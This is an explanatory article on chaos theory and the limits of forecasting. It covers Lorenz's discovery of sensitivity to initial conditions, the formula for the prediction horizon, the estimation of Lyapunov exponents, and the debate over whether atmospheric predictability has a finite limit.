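# Chaos and the limits of forecasting: how weather, climate and economic forecasters work with sensitivity to initial conditions

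## What chaos is and how it became a problem for forecasters

In science, a chaotic system is one that follows fixed rules without any randomness, never settles down or repeats, and turns tiny differences in its starting state into exponentially larger ones. Forecasters cannot measure the present exactly, so when they forecast a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is no better than a guess from past averages. Weather forecasters learned this largely through Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and climate scientists and economists have since had to ask how far the same problem affects them.

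### The rerun

Lorenz came to the problem through a dispute about forecasting methods. In the 1950s some meteorologists forecast with linear formulas. For example, tomorrow's temperature in New York might equal one constant, plus a second constant times today's temperature in Chicago, plus similar terms. Some believed that such formulas could do as well as any other method. *The Essence of Chaos* (Lorenz, 1993) describes a plan to test this belief on artificial weather. A computer would solve a set of nonlinear equations, and the formulas would then have to predict the solution as if it were a record of real observations. Running the program again would "predict" the artificial weather exactly, so the formulas would have to be perfect to match the best possible method.

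The test needed weather that did not repeat, because a formula can predict a repeating cycle by copying the last one. Lorenz used a simplified model of the atmosphere, reduced in stages to twelve variables. Early versions settled into a steady state or a regular cycle. Irregular weather appeared only when he let the heating vary with longitude as well as latitude, and the linear formulas predicted it poorly. The computer, a Royal McBee LGP-30 about the size of a large desk, took a minute to simulate a day and printed each variable to three decimal places.

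Lorenz once wanted to look at part of a run in more detail, so he stopped the machine, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and started it again. An hour later the computer had simulated about two months, and the new weather looked nothing like the old. He suspected a weak vacuum tube, but a fault would have produced a sudden break, and the two printouts had diverged gradually. They agreed at first, then differed by a unit or so in the last decimal place, then in the place before that. The difference doubled roughly every four simulated days, and during the second month all resemblance disappeared. The computer's memory held more digits than the printout showed, so Lorenz had restarted the run from rounded numbers.

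In the best-known example of the rounding, from the science writer James Gleick's *Chaos*, 0.506127 became 0.506. The arithmetic fits the story well. The error is 0.000127, about one part in four thousand. If it doubles every four days, after 52 days it reaches 1.04, twice the size of the original number. The digits and the date are less certain. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine has 0.785329 becoming 0.785, though both accounts could be right, since the line held a dozen numbers. Gleick puts the rerun in the winter of 1961, but Lorenz recalled describing the effect at a meeting in Tokyo in 1960.

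Lorenz quickly saw the consequence for real weather. Nobody measures temperature and wind to three decimal places across the globe, and forecasters have to interpolate between observing stations. If the atmosphere behaved like the twelve-variable model, long-range forecasting would be impossible.

### States, trajectories and attractors

The state of a system is the set of values of all its variables at one instant. For a simple pendulum, these are the position and velocity of the bob. The initial condition is the state when a forecast starts. A rule is deterministic if each state can lead to only one next state. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a trajectory, a sequence of states that forms a path through a space with one axis for each variable.

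Most systems that interest forecasters lose energy through friction and receive it from outside, as the atmosphere does from the sun. Even from very different starting points, such systems end up moving among the same limited set of states, which mathematicians call the attractor. For the pendulum of a wound clock, the attractor is a single closed loop, the regular swing to which the pendulum returns after a nudge. A chaotic system also stays on its attractor, but it never settles into a repeating loop.

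*Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) proved that a system with a finite number of bounded variables must be sensitive to its starting conditions if it never repeats itself. Such a system must sooner or later come very close to a state it has been in before. Lorenz later compared this to driving golf balls onto one green, which cannot hold an unlimited number of balls that all lie at least a foot apart. If small differences between states always stayed small, the system would from then on have to stay close to its own past and so keep repeating it. In a system that does not repeat, small differences must therefore grow. The proof does not establish how fast they grow, which is measured by the Lyapunov exponent.

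Chaos is easy to confuse with randomness. In a random process, such as a coin toss, the same state can lead to more than one outcome. A ball in an old-fashioned pinball machine obeys the laws of motion, with no new human choice after the launch. Its path is still hard to predict because a small difference in direction can grow about tenfold at every pin. Lorenz reckoned that measuring the direction to a thousandth of a degree would extend the forecast by only two or three pins. Real objects always have a little true randomness too. Lorenz was willing to call a real system chaotic if a fairly realistic model of it, with the randomness removed, would still look random.

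Being chaotic is also different from being complicated. Lorenz told Gleick that the tides are as complicated as the atmosphere, yet people trust tide forecasts so completely that they hardly think of them as forecasts. A system with only three variables can be chaotic.

A growing error is not sufficient evidence of chaos either. If an object slides without friction over a flat surface, a slight change in its speed will eventually leave it far from where it would have been. But the gap grows in proportion to time instead of doubling at regular intervals, and the path is a straight line.

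### The three-variable system

Lorenz wanted a simpler example than the twelve-variable model and found one in 1961, on a visit to Barry Saltzman of the Travelers Weather Center in Connecticut. Saltzman was studying convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below, with seven equations. One solution kept varying irregularly. Lorenz noticed that four of its seven variables soon became very small, so the other three must be sustaining the behaviour without them. The next morning he put those three on his own computer and found the same irregular behaviour.

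The equations describe a layer of fluid, warm underneath and cool on top, that turns over in rolls. X stands for the intensity of the turning, and its sign gives the direction. Y stands for the temperature difference between the rising and the sinking currents. Z measures how far the temperature, from the bottom of the layer to the top, departs from an even gradient. The rates of change are:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

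dY/dt = X(r − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

Here σ is the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its thermal conductivity, b depends on the shape of the rolls, and r is the strength of the heating relative to the level needed to start convection. Lorenz set σ to 10, b to 8/3 and r to 28. He took the value of σ from Saltzman, who had chosen it to suit water. This was lucky, because with a σ of 1, a natural value for air, the solutions would have been periodic.

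The fluid could in principle turn steadily in either direction. These two steady motions are fixed points, with X and Y both about 8.5 or both about −8.5, and Z at 27. Once r exceeds 24.74, neither is stable. The trajectory circles one of the points in a widening spiral until it swings across to the other, where it begins to spiral again. The two spirals are the lobes of the attractor, and from a suitable angle they look like the wings of a butterfly. In Lorenz's computation the trajectory stayed in one lobe for about 1,650 steps. After that it changed sides at irregular intervals, sometimes after one circuit and sometimes after several.

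This irregular sequence follows a simple rule. Lorenz recorded the highest value of Z in each circuit and plotted it against the highest value in the next. The points fell on a single tent-shaped curve, so each peak determines the next. A peak above about 38.5 sends the trajectory to the other lobe. But because the curve is steeper than 45 degrees everywhere, any small error in one peak becomes larger in the next.

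Lorenz also used an idealised version of the curve, which makes the effect easy to work out by hand. The rule takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it if it is below one half, and subtracts its double from 2 if it is above. A number above one half means that the trajectory changes lobes. A start of 0.2 gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. A start of 0.201 gives 0.402, 0.804, 0.392, 0.784, and the gap between the two sequences doubles at each step. At the ninth step the first sequence is at 0.4 and the second at 0.912, so the first trajectory stays in its lobe and the second crosses to the other. Someone who knew the starting number only to two decimal places would have predicted the switches correctly for eight steps and then begun to get them wrong, and could not have told from the calculated sequence that this had happened.

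Lorenz thought the evidence for all this was strong, but he did not consider it a mathematical proof because it rested on a finite computation. In 2002 the mathematician Warwick Tucker proved that the attractor has the structure Lorenz had inferred.

Lorenz applied this result to the atmosphere and concluded that, beyond some point in the future, no method can forecast the weather unless the forecaster knows its present state exactly. He was more cautious about whether the atmosphere met the conditions of the theorem, because people do not usually treat it as finite or deterministic, and nobody has watched it for long enough to be certain that it never repeats. So he added an argument that does not assume determinism. If, since observations began, the weather has twice been in states so alike that instruments could not tell them apart, and different weather followed each time, then no forecasting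 scheme based on those observations could have been right both times.

He also gave no figure for the limit, writing that it could be "a few days or a few centuries". To find out, he suggested running a realistic model twice from nearly identical initial conditions and seeing how long the two runs stayed close.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré encountered the same behaviour in the late nineteenth century while studying three bodies that move under each other's gravity, but Lorenz did not know that work when he began his search. Lorenz did not use the word "chaos" in 1963, as Science News noted in *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*. It spread as a technical term after the mathematicians Tien Yien Li and James Yorke put it in the title of a 1975 paper.

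### Initial error and model error

The same program produced both the original run and the rerun, so the difference between them came entirely from the starting numbers. A difference between the true starting state and the one the forecaster uses is called initial error. Forecasters of real weather also face model error, which comes from wrong or missing equations.

Model error would spoil forecasts even if every observation were perfect. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Palmer (2024) gives the example of current global weather models, which divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres across in the best models, and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Real air varies over that distance, so the model's state is slightly wrong after one step of the calculation. In a chaotic system, that error then grows much as an initial error does.

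Initial error and model error are hard to tell apart after a failed forecast, although they have different remedies. More and better observations reduce initial error, while better physics or a finer calculation reduces model error. In a 1972 talk, Lorenz blamed the forecast errors of the day on both, listing gaps in the observation of even large weather patterns, incomplete knowledge of the physics, and the approximations that any computer has to make. Chaos therefore doesn't explain every bad forecast.

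### Two kinds of prediction

Chaos also leaves some long-range predictions possible. In 1975 Lorenz distinguished two kinds of predictability. The first concerns the state that follows from a given start, such as whether it will rain in Boston on Thursday. The second concerns how a system's statistics respond when outside conditions change, such as how many wet days Boston should expect in a typical summer if the air holds twice as much carbon dioxide. Initial error eventually ruins predictions of the first kind. It affects the second kind much less, because trajectories from many different starts end up on the same attractor, and the forecaster needs to know how that attractor changes. Model error can still spoil both kinds.

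In the three-variable system with r at 28, nobody who knows X, Y and Z only roughly can say which lobe the trajectory will be in after many circuits. But someone who knows nothing about their present values can still say that steady convection will become unstable if r rises from 20 to 28. The seasons are an everyday example of this difference. Lorenz remarked to Gleick that anyone can predict that next summer will be warmer than this winter, and that people give forecasters no credit for it because they "knew that already".

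Lorenz made a similar point in his 1972 talk, though its title, which asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas, has distracted attention from it. He left the question open, but proposed that over the years tiny disturbances do not make tornadoes more or less frequent, and at most change the order in which such events occur. If so, a butterfly could ruin a prediction of the first kind without affecting one of the second kind.

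Philip Merilees, who convened the session, wrote the title of this talk when he could not reach Lorenz, who had until then used a sea gull as his example. As Palmer points out, the substance came from a technical paper that Lorenz published in 1969, about flows in which motions of many sizes affect one another. Many accounts wrongly trace the talk to the 1963 system, and the butterfly shape of its attractor encourages the mistake. The three equations of that system contain no interaction between large and small motions, so they cannot show whether a disturbance the size of a butterfly ever grows to the size of a storm. In the 1963 system, forecasters can predict as far ahead as they like if they make the initial error small enough, whereas the 1969 paper argued that in some flows the horizon stays finite unless the error is exactly zero.

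## Working out how far ahead a chaotic system can be forecast

In a system like the 1963 one, a smaller initial error always allows a longer forecast, and forecasters can calculate how much longer. They want to know the prediction horizon, the lead time at which the forecast error reaches a tolerance they set beforehand. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the tolerance, the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful.
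2. Estimate the initial error, in the same units as the tolerance.
3. Measure how fast small errors grow in the system.
4. Put the three numbers into the horizon formula.

The first step is to choose how much error to tolerate, which is a matter of judgement because it depends on what the forecast is for. The upper limit is the typical difference between two states picked at random from the attractor, since a forecast with an error that large is no better than a guess.

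### The horizon formula

Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially on average. An initial error δ becomes about δe^(λt) after a time t, where e is roughly 2.718 and λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which very small errors grow. The forecast reaches its horizon T when the error equals the tolerance Δ:

δe^(λT) = Δ

Dividing both sides by δ, taking natural logarithms and dividing by λ gives the formula:

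T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of 2.718. The error-doubling time is a little shorter, at ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) gives an exponent of 0.35 to 0.5 per day for the atmosphere, so the fastest-growing errors double in roughly 1.5 to 2 days.

Better measurement extends the forecast horizon only slowly because the horizon grows with the logarithm of Δ/δ. If forecasters make the initial error a thousand times smaller, Δ/δ becomes a thousand times larger and its logarithm rises by ln 1000, or about 6.9. The horizon therefore moves out by about 6.9 Lyapunov times, or about ten error-doubling times, however accurate the original measurements were. To gain the same amount again, forecasters must reduce the error by another factor of a thousand. Relaxing the tolerance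 has the same effect as improving the measurement by the same factor.

*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) reports the common rule of thumb that nobody can make meaningful predictions beyond two or three Lyapunov times. By the formula, this is right only if the initial error is between a seventh and a twentieth of the tolerance. With a finer measurement, the horizon is longer.

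### A worked example

The logistic map is a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

x → 4x(1 − x)

The logistic map is closely related to the tent-shaped rule from the previous section, which doubles a small gap at every step. If a sequence y follows the tent rule, then x = sin²(πy/2) follows the logistic map. Converting y to x changes the size of individual gaps but not their average growth over a long run, so the logistic map also doubles errors on average, and its λ is ln 2, or about 0.693 per step.

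Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and the initial error is 0.000001. The ratio is 100,000, its natural logarithm is 11.5, and dividing by 0.693 gives 16.6, so the horizon is about 17 steps. An initial error a thousand times smaller extends the horizon by ten steps, to about 27.

Here is what happens to two actual sequences that start a millionth apart:

| Step | First sequence | Second sequence | Gap |
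|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0.022492 | 0.022487 | 0.000005 |
| 8 | 0.447617 | 0.447895 | 0.00028 |
| 12 | 0.554165 | 0.549720 | 0.0044 |
| 16 | 0.582565 | 0.511438 | 0.071 |
| 17 | 0.972732 | 0.999477 | 0.027 |
| 18 | 0.106097 | 0.002092 | 0.104 |
| 19 | 0.379361 | 0.008351 | 0.371 |
| 20 | 0.941785 | 0.033125 | 0.909 |

The gap first exceeds 0.1 at step 18, one step later than the formula predicts, and by step 20 the second sequence is useless as a forecast of the first. If the second sequence starts at 0.300000001 instead, the gap first exceeds 0.1 at step 28, exactly the ten extra steps expected. Two numbers picked at random from a long run of this map differ by about 0.41 on average, which is the upper limit for any tolerance here.

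Angelidis and colleagues tested the formula on a much larger scale. To get a correct sequence for comparison, they ran the tent rule in whole-number fractions, which a computer can do without rounding, and converted the results. They then iterated the logistic map directly, keeping a fixed number of digits. With 500 digits and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gave a horizon of 1,654 steps, and the direct calculation stayed within tolerance until step 1,656. With 1,000 digits the figures were 3,315 and 3,320. Each extra digit adds about 3.3 steps, however many digits the calculation already has.

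### Measuring the growth rate

For most systems, unlike the logistic map, researchers have to measure λ. If they have the equations, they can do this by running them twice. The first run continues until it has settled onto the attractor, and the second starts from a copy of that state, shifted by a tiny amount. After a short time, the researchers divide the new gap between the runs by the old one, take the natural logarithm, and divide by the time elapsed. If the gap has grown from 0.001 to 0.0012 in 0.2 units of time, the logarithm of 1.2 is 0.182, and dividing by 0.2 gives a growth rate of 0.91 per unit.

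Before continuing, the researcher moves the copy back towards the original, along the line between them, until the gap has its first size again. After repeating this many times, the researcher adds up all the logarithms and divides by the total time to get λ. Without the rescaling, the gap would soon be as wide as the attractor and stop growing, and the estimate of λ would fall towards zero. *Lyapunov exponents*, a chapter of the online textbook ChaosBook, calls the choice of how wide the gap may become before rescaling "a dark art". A common refinement avoids this choice by replacing the second run with linearised equations, which describe how an infinitely small gap would change.

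For the 1963 Lorenz system, λ is about 0.906 per unit of model time. Sprott (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software*, gives 0.90563, and *Structural Distinction in ODE and PDE Chaos* (2026), which rescales the gap at every time step, gives 0.906 ± 0.001. Errors therefore double about every 0.77 time units. With an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 1, the forecast horizon is 7.6 time units. Reducing the initial error to 0.000001 doubles the horizon to 15.3. Mathematicians do not know the exact value of λ, according to *Strong Fast Invertibility and Lyapunov Exponents for Linear Systems* (2021), and the only proof that it is positive is Tucker's.

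Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, also describe a quicker but less exact method without rescaling, in which the researcher plots the logarithm of the gap against time and measures the slope of the straight part. They averaged ten such runs of the Lorenz system and got a λ of 0.929, about 3 per cent above the result of their long calculation. An error of that size shifts the forecast horizon T by only 3 per cent.

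Units and settings cause larger mistakes. *Determining Lyapunov Exponents from a Time Series* (Wolf, Swift and colleagues, 1985) gives 2.16 for the Lorenz system, more than twice the usual figure, because it uses different constants in the equations and logarithms to base 2, so that λ counts bits of information lost per second. These units make the forecast horizon easy to estimate. A starting state accurate to one part in a million contains about 20 bits, so the horizon is 20 divided by 2.16, or about 9 seconds.

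Their paper is better known for showing how to estimate λ from a record of measurements when the equations are unknown. The researcher first turns a single measured variable into a full state by grouping each value with several later values at fixed intervals. The researcher then finds two moments, at least one typical cycle apart, when these states were very similar, and measures how fast the record diverges after them. When the two stretches have drifted too far apart, the researcher keeps one and replaces the other with a new stretch that lies closer to the first, in roughly the same direction from it as the old one, and continues to the end of the record. As before, λ is the average of the logarithms.

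On clean data from a simple system, these estimates can be accurate. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Chaotic Data* obtains 0.899 from sampled values of the Lorenz system. Real measurements are harder to use because noise hides the smallest gaps, which define λ, and a short record contains few near-repeats. *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026), a survey, rates the method of Wolf and colleagues as needing a long, clean record and tolerating little noise. These weaknesses matter a great deal for economic data, which are short and noisy. ChaosBook warns that an estimate from any finite run, whether of equations or data, "might be dead wrong", because the system may settle into a cycle after the run ends.

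### When the average is the wrong number

The exponent is an average over the whole attractor, but every forecast starts from one particular state. In the logistic map, if the two sequences stand at x and x′, the next step multiplies the gap between them by 4|1 − x − x′|. This factor is almost 4, twice the average, when both values are near 0 or both are near 1, and almost zero when both are near one half. At step 16 in the table, the sequences stood at 0.58 and 0.51, so the factor was only 0.38 and the gap shrank from 0.071 to 0.027. That is why the forecast lasted a step longer than the formula predicted.

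A finite-time exponent, the growth rate over a stated period from a stated starting point, captures this variation. It can be well above or below λ, or even negative. Kim (2026), in *Prediction Accuracy Can Select the Scaling Law of Required Precision*, measured how much it varies in a small model of atmospheric circulation by calculating how many more bits of precision the forecaster must supply for each extra unit of lead time. Across 64 starting states the median was 0.96 bits, but the middle half of the states ranged from 0.70 to 1.47. At the ends of that range, ten more bits would extend the forecast by about 14 time units and about 7. A single horizon calculated from λ does not show this difference, which matters when deciding how far to trust today's forecast.

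### Rounding and other errors during the run

The formula includes only the starting error, but a computer adds a new error whenever it rounds a number. Ordinary software keeps about 16 digits. For the logistic map with a tolerance of 0.01, that allows about 14 × 3.3, or 46, steps, even if the starting value is exact. A forecaster can find this limit by repeating the calculation with more digits and noting the step where the two results separate.

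Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error ε. If the initial error is δ, the total after n steps is at most Lⁿδ + ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1). When L is 2, the new errors together add almost as much to the total as an extra initial error of size ε would. Once the initial error is much smaller than ε, measuring the starting state more precisely gains almost nothing. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) applies this reasoning to models learned from data. With a perfect start and a tolerance of about 0.1, the forecast horizon is almost zero when the learned rule is off by about a hundredth, and around ten Lyapunov times when it is off by about a ten-millionth.

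### Large errors and systems with many scales

Errors cannot grow exponentially forever, because two states on the same attractor can only be so far apart. As errors approach that maximum, they grow more slowly and then level off, which forecasters call saturation. The formula therefore tends to give too short a horizon when the tolerance is close to the maximum.

The Lyapunov exponent is a much worse guide to how far ahead a system can be forecast when the system combines fast and slow parts, as the atmosphere does with gusts and weather fronts. Boffetta, Giuliani and colleagues showed this in *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* by linking two Lorenz systems, one running ten times faster than the other. Separately, the slow system had an exponent of 0.905 and the fast one 12.17. The linked system had an exponent of about 11.5, close to that of the fast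 part, but the slow part stayed predictable for much longer than that exponent implies.

Suppose the slow variables start with an error of 0.000001 and the tolerance is 1. With λ at 11.5, the formula gives a horizon of 1.2 time units. But Boffetta and colleagues found that once the error in the slow variables exceeded about 0.01, the error in the fast part had saturated and growth dropped to roughly the slow system's own rate, 0.905. The error takes 0.8 time units to reach 0.01 and another 5.1 to reach 1. The horizon is roughly 5.9, nearly five times the formula's answer.

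Their remedy is to measure growth separately at each error size. The researcher chooses a series of error sizes, each, say, twice the last, and records the average time errors take to grow from one size to the next. Dividing ln 2 by that time gives the finite-size Lyapunov exponent for that step, and adding up the times from the initial error to the tolerance gives the horizon. In a second model, which Lorenz designed to imitate large weather patterns and small convection, the exponent was about 9.9 for tiny errors and about 0.5 for large ones. This difference explains why the larger λ of a finer weather model, which includes small fast motions, does not make it worse than a coarse one at forecasting large weather patterns.

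Error growth does not always slow steadily as errors become larger. *On finite-size Lyapunov exponents in multiscale systems* (2012) reports that in systems that switch between distinct regimes, fast switching can make large errors grow far more quickly than λ implies. The formula can then overestimate how far ahead the system can be forecast, rather than underestimate it.

The tolerance can also determine which error matters. Kim's model has a large pattern that drifts at a steady rate and smaller chaotic eddies. With a tolerance of 2.70, larger than the eddies became in a long run, the forecaster could ignore them and double the lead time with only about one more bit of precision. With a tolerance of 0.35, the eddies mattered, and each extra unit of lead time required about one more bit.

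These results weaken a claim in *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems*. The survey describes how researchers used the formula to set a horizon for forecasts of daily peak electricity demand in Tunisia, and it treats that horizon as a limit on every forecasting method. The horizon is such a limit only if the error grows at one rate from its initial size up to the tolerance, and if the researchers estimated that rate correctly from the record. Demand also has slower components, such as the seasons, which a forecaster may be able to predict well beyond the horizon.

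In turbulent flow, errors do not grow at a single rate, even approximately. *Predictability in the large* derives a growth rate that varies, over a wide range of scales, with the inverse square of the error. Halving the error makes it grow four times as fast, so each further halving adds only about a quarter as much forecast time as the one before.

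## Deciding whether better measurement can extend a forecast without end

If errors of every size grow at the same rate, as the horizon formula assumes, better measurement always extends the forecast. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that in some flows, two states that differ by a small observational error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) called this claim "the real butterfly effect", also the title of their paper, to distinguish it from the ordinary sensitivity of the 1963 system.

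### Why each refinement gains less than the last

A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and the clouds contain turbulent eddies. Lorenz noted in his 1972 talk that errors in the position and strength of such a system double about every three days. Errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. Motions of different sizes affect each other, so errors in the eddies soon cause errors in the clouds and later in the whole system. Even perfect knowledge of the thousand-kilometre scale would therefore not be enough to forecast the system indefinitely.

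Palmer shows the consequence with a sum. Suppose the observations are perfect, and a model with boxes 10 kilometres wide forecasts low-pressure systems usefully for seven days. The remaining error comes from treating the air in each box as uniform. Halving the boxes confines that error to motions half the size. But if errors in those smaller motions double twice as fast, the finer model gains only 3.5 days, and the next halving gains 1.75:

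7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Halving the width of the model's boxes, however many times, cannot extend the forecast past 14 days. After ten halvings the boxes are about 10 metres wide and the horizon is ten minutes short of that limit. Each halving also needs about eight times the computing, because the model has four times as many columns of air and takes time steps half as long. Ten halvings therefore need about a billion times as much computing as the original forecast.

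Palmer chose the seven days and the factor of one half for illustration, so the 14 days is not a measurement. The sum also overstates the time gained from the first few halvings. The original seven days already include the time errors take to grow through every scale larger than the grid, and the scales just below 10 kilometres can add much less. Durran and Gingrich (2014) report in *Atmospheric Predictability* that Lorenz's 1969 calculations suggest errors at scales between 100 metres and 1 kilometre could ruin a forecast of 10-kilometre features in a few hours.

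The result seems to contradict the fact that an infinitely fine model would be the exact equations, which are deterministic and should allow a perfect forecast for ever. Palmer's answer is that the limit is singular, meaning that zero error is different in kind from an error as small as one likes. He borrows a comparison from the physicist Michael Berry. The smaller the piece of maggot someone finds in a bitten apple, the more of the maggot they have eaten. Finding none ought therefore to be the worst case, but it probably means that the apple never had a maggot.

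### How the answer depends on the energy spectrum

The gains from better measurement shrink only if small eddies spoil a forecast faster than large ones, and that depends on how much energy eddies of each size have. The energy spectrum E(k) gives the kinetic energy of motions at each wavenumber k, where a larger wavenumber means a shorter wavelength. In many flows E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), which gives a straight line of slope −p on logarithmic axes.

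The slope determines how fast eddies of each size turn over. The energy of eddies of size L is roughly k × E(k), with k proportional to 1/L, so it varies as L^(p−1). Their speed varies as the square root of that. Dividing size by speed gives the time for one turn:

turnover time ∝ L^((3−p)/2)

This estimate assumes that an error takes about one turnover time to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. With a slope of −5/3, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov derived in 1941 for three-dimensional turbulence, the turnover time varies as L^(2/3). Eddies half the size turn over in 0.63 of the time, and the series 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … adds up to 2.7. With a slope of −3, eddies of every size take equally long to turn over, and the series 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit. The table gives the time an error takes to reach and spoil the largest eddies, in units of their turnover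 time.

| Size of the eddies where the error starts (largest = 1) | Horizon, −5/3 slope | Horizon, −3 slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 2.03 | 3 |
| 1/32 | 2.53 | 6 |
| 1/1,024 | 2.69 | 11 |
| about 1/1,000,000 | 2.70 | 21 |

The last column again uses the horizon formula. In a flow with a −3 slope, the speed of an eddy is proportional to its size, so making the wind error a thousand times smaller takes ten more halvings and adds ten more units of time. With a −5/3 slope, the speed varies only as the cube root of the size. Halving the wind error then means knowing eddies an eighth as large, which turn over in a quarter of the time. *Predictability in the large* has the same law. By this argument, any slope shallower than −3 gives a finite horizon. Lorenz similarly made his claim conditional on energy not falling off too fast towards short wavelengths.

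The real atmosphere has both slopes. Durran and Gingrich, using measurements from commercial aircraft, put the −5/3 slope at wavelengths below about 400 kilometres, above which the spectrum gradually steepens to −3. An error that starts in a cloud therefore spreads quickly through the smaller scales, then reaches a range where errors of different sizes grow at roughly the same rate. There it mainly disturbs the scales at which low-pressure systems form, and these systems amplify it as they draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. So the finite limit for large weather patterns comes from the motions below 400 kilometres. If the −3 slope continued to the smallest scales, forecasters could keep extending their forecasts at the slow logarithmic rate.

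### Faults in the 1969 model

Lorenz sorted the flow into bands, each with eddies half the size of those in the band before. He calculated how the error in each band would speed up the growth of error in every other, without simulating any particular weather. He stopped the growth in a band once the error there had saturated.

The best-known fault in Lorenz's model is that it uses an equation for two-dimensional flow, which by itself produces a −3 slope, but gives the flow a −5/3 slope. With a −3 slope, the model would have had no finite limit. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, substituted equations that do produce a −5/3 slope. The error still reached the largest scales in a finite time, only a little more slowly than in Lorenz's version. When they varied the slope and the equations separately, the slope mattered more. More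 sophisticated turbulence models from the 1970s and 1980s had also given finite limits for −5/3 flows, so the conclusion does not depend on Lorenz's shortcut.

*Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) uses two-dimensional calculations to raise a different objection. In them, interactions among a great many motions made the large-scale flow more predictable, whereas Lorenz's picture suggests the opposite. This fits the arithmetic above, since two-dimensional flow has the steeper slope. The result is a good reason to expect errors to grow more slowly in the atmosphere's broad patterns, which are nearly two-dimensional. But it does not apply to motions smaller than 400 kilometres, where the observed slope is shallower.

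In papers from 2022 to 2024, Bo-Wen Shen and colleagues criticised the 1969 model. According to Vonich and Hakim's summary in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2026), the model lacks baroclinic processes, through which storms draw energy from temperature contrasts, and dissipative processes, through which friction removes energy. Shen and colleagues accept the model as an illustration of chaos but consider it unsuited to measuring how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable. Lorenz himself acknowledged the weakness in 1996.

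This criticism is right about the number of days, because a model without the processes that make storms grow cannot give a reliable time for an error to pass through the large scales. The criticism does less damage to the case that a limit exists, which depends on the motions below 400 kilometres and their spectrum. In weather models that include both missing processes, errors still level off at a finite lead time, though somewhat beyond two weeks.

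Other researchers object to the butterfly example itself. In a letter replying to Palmer, printed in Physics Today under the heading *butterfly effects*, they argued that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because its flap is so small that molecular friction soon destroys the motion. They rightly treat this as a separate question from sensitivity to initial conditions. Lorenz never singled out one flap. He began *Predictability* (1972) by pointing out that if one flap could help to generate a tornado, so could all the flaps before and after it.

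A forecast that misses only kilometre-sized eddies lasts almost as long as one that misses only butterfly-sized motions. When the energy spectrum has a −5/3 slope, the time an error takes to grow from the smallest scales to size L is proportional to L^(2/3). An error growing to 400 kilometres therefore spends only (1/400)^(2/3) of the total time, or under 2 per cent, at scales below a kilometre.

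The rapid growth of tiny errors also appears in full weather models. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig divided a realistic initial error by a thousand. The small-scale errors in their physics-based model grew much faster than the large-scale ones, and faster still on a finer grid. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same acceleration in two physics-based models but finds it mostly absent from AI weather models. In the physics-based models, the tiniest starting differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so shrinking them further extended the forecast by less and less. These models behave as Lorenz's argument predicts down to the scales they resolve, but a finite grid cannot show what would happen with infinitely small eddies.

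### Why large-scale errors matter more today

Durran and Gingrich accept that predictability has a finite limit in flows whose energy spectrum has a −5/3 slope, but they dispute that small-scale errors are what spoils forecasts in practice.

A neglected part of Lorenz's paper compares two experiments. In experiment A, he put a small error into nearly the shortest wavelengths of the model, and in experiment B, he put an error of the same absolute size into the longest. The forecast failed equally fast in both. Errors spread from large scales to small ones even faster than from small to large, so the error in experiment B soon saturated the small eddies and then spread upwards as though it had started there. A researcher watching experiment B could easily conclude, wrongly, that the error began in the smallest eddies, because the relative error first becomes noticeable there.

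Large-scale motions have more energy than small ones, so the same absolute error is a much smaller fraction of their energy. With a −5/3 slope, an error as large as all the energy at a wavelength of 10 kilometres equals (1/40)^(5/3), or 0.2 per cent, of the energy at 400 kilometres. Durran and Gingrich apply the 0.2 per cent to wind speeds as well, but energy varies with the square of speed, so the equivalent wind error is nearer 4.6 per cent. Even with this correction, if butterflies all over the world flapped together and completely changed the air's motion at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, the equivalent wind error at 400 kilometres would be about 0.0003 per cent, far below what any observing system could detect.

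They also improved the model of Rotunno and Snyder so that error growth slows gradually as errors approach saturation, and then removed the initial error from one range of scales at a time. Removing the error below 400 kilometres left the forecast virtually unchanged from the sixth hour onwards. When they instead removed the error above 400 kilometres, the error at a wavelength of 100 kilometres took about three times as long to reach the same level. They checked the model against 100-member ensembles of two winter storms on the US East Coast, run for 36 hours in a detailed weather model. The starting errors in the ensembles were largest at the longest wavelengths and began growing at once, and the simple model reproduced their growth well from the sixth hour on.

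The model is still crude. It omits the process that makes large storms grow, it cannot represent thunderclouds properly, and the comparison covered only scales between 40 and 1,000 kilometres. Within that range, though, it indicates that a denser measurement network that captures only kilometre-sized detail will improve forecasts little while errors in the broad flow remain at present levels.

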